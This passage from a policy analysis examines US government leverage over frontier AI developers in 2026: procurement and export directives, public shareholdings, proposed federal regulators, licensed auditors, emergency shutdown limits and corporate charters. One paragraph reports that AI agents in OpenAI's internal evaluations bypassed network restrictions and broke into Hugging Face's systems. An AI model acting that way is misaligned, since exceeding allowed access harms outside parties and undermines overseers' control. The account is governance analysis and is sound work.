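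The strongest binding measures all applied to a single company. In the Pentagon's case, the department set a general rule first, and a buyer may reasonably insist on the same terms from everyone. A company that refuses a buyer's terms ordinarily loses the sale. Hegseth went further and tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic on matters unrelated to the military, which is where pressure most clearly replaced regulation in the dispute. The Fable 5 directive is harder to judge. The flaw may have been serious, and only one company made the model, but without a published standard, nobody can say whether a rival with a similar flaw would have received the same letter.

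Officials took these measures under statutes on procurement, supply chains, exports and consumer protection, none of which Congress wrote for frontier AI. Some were meant mainly for foreign threats. Congress had delegated these powers, so using them was not in itself unlawful. But Congress never decided when the government may withdraw an AI model or how a developer could appeal.

The dispute also tested whether rivals would defend a company that the government mistreats, which is a condition for lasting limits on power in Weingast's model. The result was mixed. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did TechNet and three other technology trade groups, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket. Dean Ball, who has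 warned about giving regulators power over AI models, joined another brief on Anthropic's side.

### How the forecasts have done

By December 2026 the United States had no single government-led AI project, and officials were still dealing with several private developers separately. This is only mild evidence against Aschenbrenner's prediction of such a project, because the date he gave has not arrived. The government did nothing in 2026 that resembled its wartime takeovers of the railways or telephones, though a military emergency could change that quickly.

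Cheng and Katzke were right about the means the government would use. Their list of levers includes testing, contract terms and limits on foreign customers. The administration has also discussed government shareholding, which would increase state involvement without a seizure.

Their account of steady escalation fits events less well. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Voluntary testing replaced mandatory reporting, followed by a compulsory restriction on Fable 5 and then an accord under which companies police themselves. If Lin was right that the Pentagon wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, security was not the only motive either.

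Improvised government controls may be worse for private investment than rules that tighten steadily. A developer can prepare for stricter rules each year by hiring testers or delaying a launch, but it can't plan for a letter that takes its best product off the market the day it arrives. Investors evidently still accepted that risk when they bought Anthropic's shares in November, perhaps because the Fable 5 restriction had ended and the courts had blocked the widest Pentagon ban.

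### What it means for allies

The Fable 5 directive applied to any foreign national, so citizens of America's closest allies lost access too. This included British users, even though Britain's institute had helped test the model before launch.

US restrictions could do more harm to allies as they build American models into important services. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI lists cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the EU's cybersecurity agency. A similar directive against OpenAI could interrupt that work overnight, even if the partners had done nothing wrong. Although the EU can keep a model out of its own market, it can't order an American company to supply one that Washington has restricted.

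The most critical services have the strongest reason not to depend on an American model alone. Suppose an American model is worth $10 million a year more to a European bank than the best model it could run on its own computers, and a sudden cut-off would cost the bank $100 million. The bank should switch if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 10% a year. For an electricity company that gains the same benefit but would lose $1 billion, the threshold is only 1%. Keeping a second model ready would reduce the loss, so many users may prefer a backup to a complete switch.

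Chinese models that anyone can download are a possible backup, but they raise their own security concerns. European models are another, though users who need the most capable systems would lose some performance. A published American standard with advance notice and exemptions for allies would reduce the pressure to switch, with little loss of security if the US government could still act immediately in a real emergency.

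The Pentagon dispute also affects allied countries. A British or German company that supplies the Pentagon must keep Claude out of that work. The surveillance limit that Anthropic fought to keep covers only Americans, and Anthropic's military terms already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. The limit would therefore have given people in allied countries little protection even if Anthropic had won in both courts.

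## Government shareholdings in AI companies

The US government restricted Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 without owning shares in either. It has acquired stakes in 41 other companies since President Trump's second term began, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Earlier governments also took stakes, but mostly in wars or crises and with the approval of Congress. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the recent deals total about $30 billion, mostly in chips, minerals and quantum computing. It also reports that analysts consider the legal authority for many of the deals untested.

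A public stake in an AI developer could take several forms.

| Form | Who decides | Who gets the profits |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Private owners | Private owners and the government, in proportion to their shares |
| Voting shares with board seats | Private owners and the government, or the government alone if it has most of the votes | Private owners and the government, in proportion to their shares |
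| Special share with a veto | Private owners, except that the government can block certain decisions | Private owners |
| Public wealth fund | Private owners, unless the fund can vote its shares | Private owners, with the fund's portion going to citizens or public programmes |
| Full ownership | Officials, or managers they appoint | The government |

The government has a special share in US Steel that lets it veto some of the company's decisions. Shleifer and Vishny's model suggests that politicians would like this form of shareholding best, because they get some control while private owners bear the cost.

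### The Intel stake

The US government's largest stake is in the chipmaker Intel, which had won grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. In August 2025 Intel agreed to give the government 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company, in return for $8.9 billion that the government had already awarded but not yet paid. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) states that the government would pay $5.7 billion of this early and release Intel from most of its obligations under the main grant.

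Intel (2025) called the government's ownership passive. The government has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it must normally vote as the board recommends. But it can vote as it likes on anything that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips, the government can also buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At the share price on 1 December 2026, that right would be worth about $10 billion to the government, at the other shareholders' expense. Selling the foundry business would therefore be very expensive for Intel.

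Documents from a shareholder's lawsuit suggest that Intel had little choice. Trump had called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department lawyer then told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse, but warned of consequences he couldn't predict. According to *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026), the board's papers also mentioned how the administration could help Intel, "including with customers". Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won the immediate release of the grants. A judge will hear the case on 10 December.

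If Intel's notes are accurate, the government changed the terms of a subsidy after the company had made plans that relied on it, much as Vernon's theory predicts. An AI developer that accepts federal money or cheap power for a data centre could later have its terms changed in the same way.

The US government's stake in Intel has made a large but unstable paper profit. The shares were worth about $11 billion when Intel agreed to the deal, $61.7 billion on 30 June 2026 and $27.1 billion on 1 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). The government has been free to sell since 27 August, but only through broad public offerings.

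Intel also warned investors that having the government as a large shareholder could expose it to subsidy laws and other restrictions abroad, where it made 76% of its sales. AI developers with many foreign customers would face a similar risk, especially after the Fable 5 directive showed those customers that Washington could cut off their access.

A developer wouldn't protect itself from political interference by refusing to give shares to the government. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, less than two weeks after forcing him to resign. Trump had publicly called for Huang's return, although the government owned no stake in Nvidia.

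### Proposals for AI developers

Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested a government stake to the administration in early 2025. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its latest valuation of $852 billion. Under the proposal, other leading American developers would also give 5% each, and a public fund would hold all the shares. Ziady notes in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* that the plan might need an act of Congress. By early December 2026 neither side had announced an agreement.

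President Trump likes the general idea. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports him saying that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the industry. He has also talked about a stake in Nvidia, and in December officials said those remarks should be taken seriously. But in November he had raised legal concerns, such as whether a stake would expose the government to charges of insider trading. The administration has not set out terms for a stake in any AI developer.

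Senator Bernie Sanders has the most detailed plan. His U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in new shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, halving the existing owners' portion. The government would receive half of every class of shares, so founders could not keep control by holding shares with extra votes. The bill also covers chips, data centres and advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work within 90 days.

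A seven-person commission would vote the shares and choose representatives for each company's board. With half of the votes, it could block a shareholder decision but would need some private shareholders' support to pass one. Sanders introduced the bill in June 2026, and Roll Call wrote that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so he would have to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take control. It would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

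Anthropic has announced its own fund, which would give nothing to the government. The company would put 5% of its shares into a subsidiary that could give money to charities or directly to groups of people. The board could add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rose by 50% above a baseline, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The fund would share some of the profits, but Anthropic, not elected officials, would decide who received them.

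Governments elsewhere are also considering stakes. The Indian government has reportedly shown interest in buying part of Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that builds models for Indian languages. Sarvam is not a frontier developer, so the Indian government would probably gain less from its profits than from having a domestic supplier that the US government can't restrict.

### What a stake would pay

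The yearly payment to each person is

Payment = government's share × profit × portion paid out ÷ population

If OpenAI made $20 billion a year after tax and paid half of it to shareholders, a 5% stake would receive $500 million a year, or about $1.47 for each of 340 million Americans. If ten developers each made $100 billion a year and paid out half, a 5% stake in all of them would bring each person about $74 a year.

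Sanders promises far more because he would take half of each company. He estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and could pay more than $1,000 per person each year, according to the Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). These payments would cost about $350 billion a year, or 5% of the fund's value. But Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, and private shareholders would receive the same dividends on their half, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. That is about ten times Anthropic's recent annualized revenue. Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies don't yet make a profit.

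He also argues that the public can't lose money even if AI shares crash. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments could still lose that income. Alaska's oil fund payments fell from $3,284 per resident in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

### Why not just tax the profits?

Supporters of public stakes argue that AI developers trained their models on everyone's writing, art and code, so everyone should share the gains. They also expect AI to reduce the wages that governments now tax. Both are reasons to collect money from AI companies, which governments can do without owning shares.

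American companies pay 21% of their profits in federal tax. A company that earns $100 before tax keeps $79, and a 5% government shareholding's portion of that is just under $4. The government could collect about as much by raising these companies' tax rate to 25%. It would have no shares to manage, and new developers would pay the tax too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested taxes on AI companies as one way to fund a basic income.

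The financial advantage of shares is that they can rise in value years before a company has profits to tax. The government would benefit from that rise only if it sold some of the shares or borrowed against them.

The stronger argument for stakes is about legitimacy, since people may be more willing to accept a disruptive technology if they own part of it. Polls found majority support for putting half of AI companies' stock in a public fund. A payment of $1.47 a year is unlikely to make people more accepting of AI. A large fund might, but voters could also come to see it as something companies gave in exchange for lenient treatment.

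The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* describes OpenAI's offer of a stake as a possible political shield against regulation. OpenAI had reason to want one in July 2026, soon after the White House had asked it to limit a model's release. But that request can't have been Altman's original reason, because he had first suggested a stake more than a year before it.

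### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of a developer loses money when a safety rule reduces the developer's profits. Suppose a new testing rule costs a developer $2 billion a year before tax, and investors value the company at 25 times its profit after tax. The company's value would fall by $39.5 billion. The government would also collect $420 million less in tax each year, a loss worth $10.5 billion at the same multiple.

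| Government's stake | Value of lost tax | Fall in value of its shares | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.5 billion | $0 | $10.5 billion |
| 5% | $10.5 billion | $2.0 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 50% | $10.5 billion | $19.8 billion | $30.3 billion |

A 5% stake would raise the government's loss by only about a fifth, because the government already takes a large share of the company's profits through tax. A 50% stake would nearly triple the loss. A careful regulator would ignore the fall in the value of the government's shares, since the rule's cost already includes the $2 billion a year and adding the fall would count the same loss twice.

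Officials may not be so careful. Few people notice a small fall in tax revenue, but anyone can look up a share price, and Trump regularly points to the government's gains on Intel. A president who boasts about a stake may not want his own regulator to announce that the company's new model is unsafe. Edwards and Waverman's study of telephone regulation found that regulators favoured state-owned companies unless the regulators were independent enough of ministers.

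A stake in only one developer would also give the government a reason to favour that developer over its rivals. Under OpenAI's proposal, the government would reduce this problem by taking the same percentage of each leading company. But it would then profit when the leaders kept their prices high and newcomers stayed out, so equal stakes could make high barriers to competition more likely.

Bailouts are another danger. If a developer were about to fail, a government that owned part of it would have a financial reason to rescue it, and might also face pressure from millions of citizens waiting for their payments. Bortolotti and Faccio found signs of this in privatised companies that governments still controlled. Sanders's bill bars the fund from rescuing AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money.

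### The case for full public ownership

The best argument for full state ownership comes from Hart and colleagues, who point out that private owners profit from shortcuts that no contract rules out. A state-owned developer could delay a model without worrying about its share price, and could publish its safety research. Voters could also replace the politicians responsible for its decisions, which they can't do with the founders of Anthropic or OpenAI.

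But public ownership wouldn't remove the pressure to hurry, because officials worried about China might rush a model out as readily as a company worried about its competitors. It would also be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth about $2.4 trillion at OpenAI's March valuation and Anthropic's listing price, roughly a third of what the federal government spends in a year.

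The more serious objection is that public ownership removes a check on the government. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans because its managers didn't work for the president. If the company had been state-owned, he could have replaced them. Officials could also change what a state-owned model tells millions of people about an election or a war, and the public might never find out.

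Partial ownership can create some of this danger too. Under Sanders's bill, the commission's board representatives could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of a company's profits, and nobody could challenge them in court for it. Those goals are reasonable, but broad enough that a later commission could use them to justify political changes to a model. Sanders has said that board members could try to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. Congress could instead pass a law on such decisions, which would apply equally to every company and which courts could review.

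The bill has some protections against political control. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, they would have to publish their votes, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. But the president would choose all of them from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader, so one party could control every list. Courts may also strike down the limit on dismissal, as the Supreme Court did in 2021 with a similar protection for the director of the agency that controls Fannie Mae.

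### Would safeguards work?

Supporters of public stakes propose keeping them passive, holding them in a separate fund, and making sure that government ownership doesn't exempt a company from the law.

A passive stake gives officials fewer ways to direct a company, but the terms of the US government's stake in Intel are a poor model. Because the government normally has to vote with the board, its shares help protect Intel's directors against challenges from other shareholders. Non-voting shares would avoid this. Under either arrangement, the government would still have an interest in higher profits, and officials could still use contracts and export controls to influence the company.

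A separate fund would help more if its managers didn't answer to the officials who regulate AI. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and also issued the directive that took Fable 5 off the market. If the government copied the Intel deal for an AI developer, the same department could own part of the company and decide whether to recall its models.

The fund should also own more than AI shares. Alaska's fund, often the model for these proposals, invests oil money in many kinds of assets. Norway's oil fund invests only abroad, so it doesn't own the companies that Norway's own regulators supervise most closely. An American fund could gradually sell most of its AI shares and buy a broad mix of other assets. If it sold nine-tenths of a 5% stake, it would lose about $0.2 billion on its AI shares in the earlier example instead of $2 billion. The public would give up some of the gains if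 AI companies kept growing faster than the rest of the market. Under Sanders's bill, by contrast, no payment from the fund could require the sale of shares.

Exemption from the law is mainly a problem when the government owns a company outright. States have little power under the Constitution to regulate federal bodies, so California might be unable to enforce its AI law against a federally owned developer unless Congress gave permission. A private company with a 5% government stake would remain subject to state law. It might still get an informal exemption if a federal agency chose not to investigate it. A promise of equal treatment in the fund's founding law would do little to prevent that, since courts rarely order an agency to open a case.

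## Rules and institutions proposed to keep the balance

In June 2026 a federal directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, and officials published no evidence to support the directive. By September the same government was trusting developers to regulate themselves. Fixing either problem can make the other worse, because a regulator strong enough to overrule the largest companies also gives a president a new way to punish them.

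### A specialist federal regulator

Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator for frontier AI inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The proposals differ mainly in who tests the models and whether developers need permission to release them.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
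|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | An under secretary chosen by the commerce secretary | A new Commerce regulator | Commerce's existing AI testing centre and the commerce secretary |
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | Emergency orders | No release without approval | Emergency orders, and a block on unacceptably dangerous models |
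| Appeal | Expedited hearing, then federal courts in Washington | Ordinary court review, unless the bill changes it | Sponsors promise due process |
| Stronger state laws | Survive, under the November revision | Survive | Survive |
| Status in early December 2026 | July version in committee, revision under way | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

All three regulators would answer to a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the July bill lets the secretary appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation, which every other under secretary in the department needs. The omission is probably a drafting accident, according to the post, but it would still leave senators unable to reject someone too close to the industry or to the president. A safety regulator in Commerce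 would also face a conflict of duties like the Atomic Energy Commission's, because the department promotes American business and holds the government's Intel shares.

Funding may matter more than the appointment rules. According to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for Commerce's testing centre, which then had $15 million. Anthropic earns $15 million in about two hours. The sponsors' summary of the July bill doesn't give a budget, and Hashim and colleagues don't discuss funding in their comparison of the three bills. Legislators can easily and quietly weaken an agency that needs a new appropriation every year. New York charges developers a fee instead, which avoids the yearly fight over appropriations.

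It also matters whether a regulator can act before a model is publicly released. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. A licence required only for public release would have come too late. The SAFE draft would require tests before a company uses a model internally, and the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict internal use.

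Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). So it might not have applied to the breach, which began during a test.

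The sponsors have greatly narrowed their proposals to override state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept pre-emption before Lori Trahan agreed, according to the Institute for Law & AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that their June draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. The July bill barred only new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision of 19 November would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Somebody would still have to decide whether a state law is weaker, and developers would have a strong incentive to litigate that question.

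None of the three is close to passing. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July bill as pending in committee. He has not formally joined Trahan's revision. Only the SAFE draft has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. That is short of the 60 votes most Senate bills need and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. Even if the SAFE draft became law, most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

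### Rules for companies instead of models

Any such law has to define whom it covers. California and the European Union count the computing operations used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes instead to cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount.

A computing threshold can quickly become a poor way to decide which models to regulate. Shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which got better results by working longer on each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Counting the operations is also difficult, because lawmakers must decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails halfway and the company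 restarts it. They must also decide whether a smaller, more efficient model is covered if a covered model helped to design it. Developers would argue for rules that kept their models below the threshold.

A company-level rule is harder to evade because a company can't easily hide billions of dollars of spending. It can also cover conduct not tied to any single model, such as how a developer protects secret methods or watches for sabotage by its own staff. Because it exempts small developers, it is unlikely to shield the leading companies from competition.

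This approach settles which companies the law covers but not what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately take no position on how strict the duties should be, so an industry that lost the argument over coverage could still obtain weak duties. They offer financial services as a successful precedent, but Kwak found that banking regulators absorbed the industry's outlook. The approach also carries some risk of state control, because an official with authority over a whole company can ask about almost anything it does. Conversely, the law could fail to cover a small company that finds a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model.

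The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Its duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and they increase with company size. The heaviest fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. A rich developer that reached the frontier with less computing would apparently have none of these duties.

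### Private inspectors with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments license private regulators. Governments would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate. Developers would have to buy regulation from a licensed firm of their choice, and the firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

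*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that AI developers could choose to be certified by private bodies. A developer that met a body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The government would authorise several such bodies and could withdraw its approval. Ball prefers this to a central regulator partly because no single agency would hold all the power. The drawback is that people injured by a misused model could no longer sue a certified developer for it.

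Both designs would bring in expertise that is hard to attract on civil service salaries. They also create a new company that someone can capture. Suppose an audit firm makes $10 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report has a 40% chance of losing the firm that contract, reporting honestly costs it an expected $20 million. If the government has a 10% chance of discovering a false report, the penalty must exceed $200 million to make honesty more profitable. Competition makes this worse when there are only about five large customers, because losing one could cost an auditor a fifth of its market.

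The best evidence on who should pay AI auditors comes from a two-year experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80% at those plants, which then polluted less. Rechecking would probably work less well for AI, because a judgement about a model's safety is much harder to recheck than a pollution reading, but assigning and paying auditors centrally would work as it did in Gujarat.

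American AI proposals mostly let developers choose or pay their own verifiers, as the White House Accord does. The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire their own, although Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent. Those verifiers would at least judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, whereas Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan. But the bill counts precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a developer can claim enormous benefits for almost any model. California has enacted SB 813, on independent verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

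With so few developers, the government could also do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests this might be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from nothing. It would remove the commercial conflict of interest, but it would also put officials inside every leading developer.

An independently paid auditor can still fail if the developer controls what it sees. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Such access depends heavily on the developer's own staff, as a dispute at OpenAI showed the next month. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive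 information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the complaint concerned how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates OpenAI's models, and that talking to METR was his job.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Companies need to protect secrets, and evaluators need employees to speak candidly. In either case, the developer alone wrote the rules on what its staff could tell an evaluator, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty. A statute could instead list what employees may always disclose to a licensed auditor and let an outside body hear disputes. Otherwise, even an auditor who works on site may hear only what employees feel safe saying.

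Finding a problem in an audit does not ensure that the company will fix it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Those tools include the power to order changes, which again involves the government.

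### Limits on the government

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is the most carefully limited of those proposed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes how it worked in the July version.

1. The commerce secretary must find an imminent risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve weapons, serious crimes committed without human oversight, or a model escaping control.
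2. A provisional order lasts 45 days. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. Renewal requires a fresh finding.
4. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.
5. Congress receives a copy of every order.

No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. Under such a law, the administration would have had to publish its reasons for restricting Fable 5 and defend them before a judge. It could still have tried to present the restriction as an ordinary export control, so the limit depends on courts examining the real reason for a restriction. Congress could further reduce this risk by amending the export and procurement statutes.

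Even a short suspension order gives officials leverage. Anthropic earns about $186 million a day. If the suspended model brought in half of that, a 45-day order would cost the company about $4.2 billion in revenue. A developer might make major concessions in private to avoid an order it expected to defeat in court. Time limits and judicial review therefore work best when officials must also report the requests and threats they make before issuing any order.

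A law that sets a deadline for reviewing new models also has to say what happens when the government misses it. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model and allow one 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This stops officials from holding a model back by doing nothing, but it also means that developers gain from an understaffed agency. The Institute for Security and Technology raises the same objection to a plan from OpenAI. If a model needed approval however long the review took, a staff shortage would hurt developers instead, and a president could punish one of them by leaving its application unreviewed.

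Companies will ask for limits on government that suit them. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), it would have let the government block a model only for an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have overridden some state laws. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that this could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

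The numbers in Anthropic's trigger closely resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a high threshold after losing its best product overnight. But with a high threshold, evidence of an imminent catastrophe may arrive too late to act on. A lower threshold for short pauses and a higher one for long bans would fit the uncertainty better. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a new outline that would let the government block models that independent tests found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

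General rules would also make it harder for officials to single out one company. If officials find a dangerous flaw in one company's model, the law could require them to publish the standard the model failed, with the technical details removed, and promptly test rival models against it. Rivals would then have a reason to object to a bad standard.

### Charters, trusts and the stock market

Some AI companies have tried to limit themselves through their own governance. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The board had full legal authority to dismiss him, but the staff and investors the company needed supported him.

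OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit, got OpenAI to promise that a safety committee could halt a release and that directors would put the mission first on safety questions. Both attorneys general are elected, and they have some power over OpenAI that the president does not control.

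Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the powers of its trust without the trustees' consent. Those powers are therefore most secure while the founders, who hold a majority of the general votes, agree with the trustees.

Listing on the stock market changes these arrangements. A listed company must publish audited accounts and can face lawsuits if it misleads investors, including about safety. Under Delaware law, listing also makes the public purpose easier to enforce. To sue directors for neglecting it, shareholders in an unlisted company need at least 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic's listing value would be $30 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. People who own no shares still can't sue, and most shareholders will care more about the share price than the public purpose.

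Less than two weeks after Anthropic's listing, Amodei said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. This is mild evidence that a listed developer can still accept a costly delay, but little evidence of what one would do after a bad year, when shareholders are less patient.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that the government write the charters, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and reapproval every ten years. Its board would have seats for a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Companies would then have a strong reason to seek power over the legislators who decide whether they can operate. Owners would also be investing in data centres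 with no assurance that a later Congress would let them keep operating, the situation Vernon described.

### More than one body that can say no

A private charter and a federal agency can both fail, so some researchers would spread authority more widely. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that companies build frontier models, evaluators check them and governments may have authority to stop them, but nothing connects these roles. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the system while doing so can still help, with those people held accountable if they don't.

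Under one proposal, every developer would publish who inside the company can stop a model, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check the results. A proper answer would have to name a person and a date, give a number that others can measure, and describe a stop that someone has used or tested. The proposal also includes a supervisor with authority to stop a system, and two published figures comparing how long a model takes to build with how long it takes to check.

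The proposal's main attraction is that a company could publish such answers immediately without slowing down. To support it, Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms, such as referees and automatic halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began as one small rule. But the sample includes only mechanisms that survived, so it can't show how many other small first steps led nowhere. Publication alone would also give outsiders no way to stop a model.

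If several bodies can stop a model, the law must say how many have to agree. Suppose each of three independent checkers has a 40% chance of missing a dangerous flaw and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model.

| Who can stop a model | Dangerous model gets through | Safe model stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A single checker | 40% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 6% | 27% |
| Any two of the three | 35% | 3% |

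One way to combine the advantages would be to let any checker impose a pause of a few days but require a second checker to agree to a longer one. The benefit disappears if the checkers aren't independent, because three bodies that all rely on the developer's own test results will tend to miss the same flaw.

States could supply some of this independence. On 18 November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations that would let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to develop more capable AI. Hadfield was one of his advisers. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of this is law and that the legislature returns on 7 December. A California agency could act against a developer that the White House was protecting. It could also shut down a model after the developer had won its case in Washington, because the FRONTIER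 Act's limits bind only federal officials. Dividing authority protects against one bad regulator, but it means companies have to satisfy more regulators and the public has to hold more of them accountable.

### Strong powers in the wrong hands

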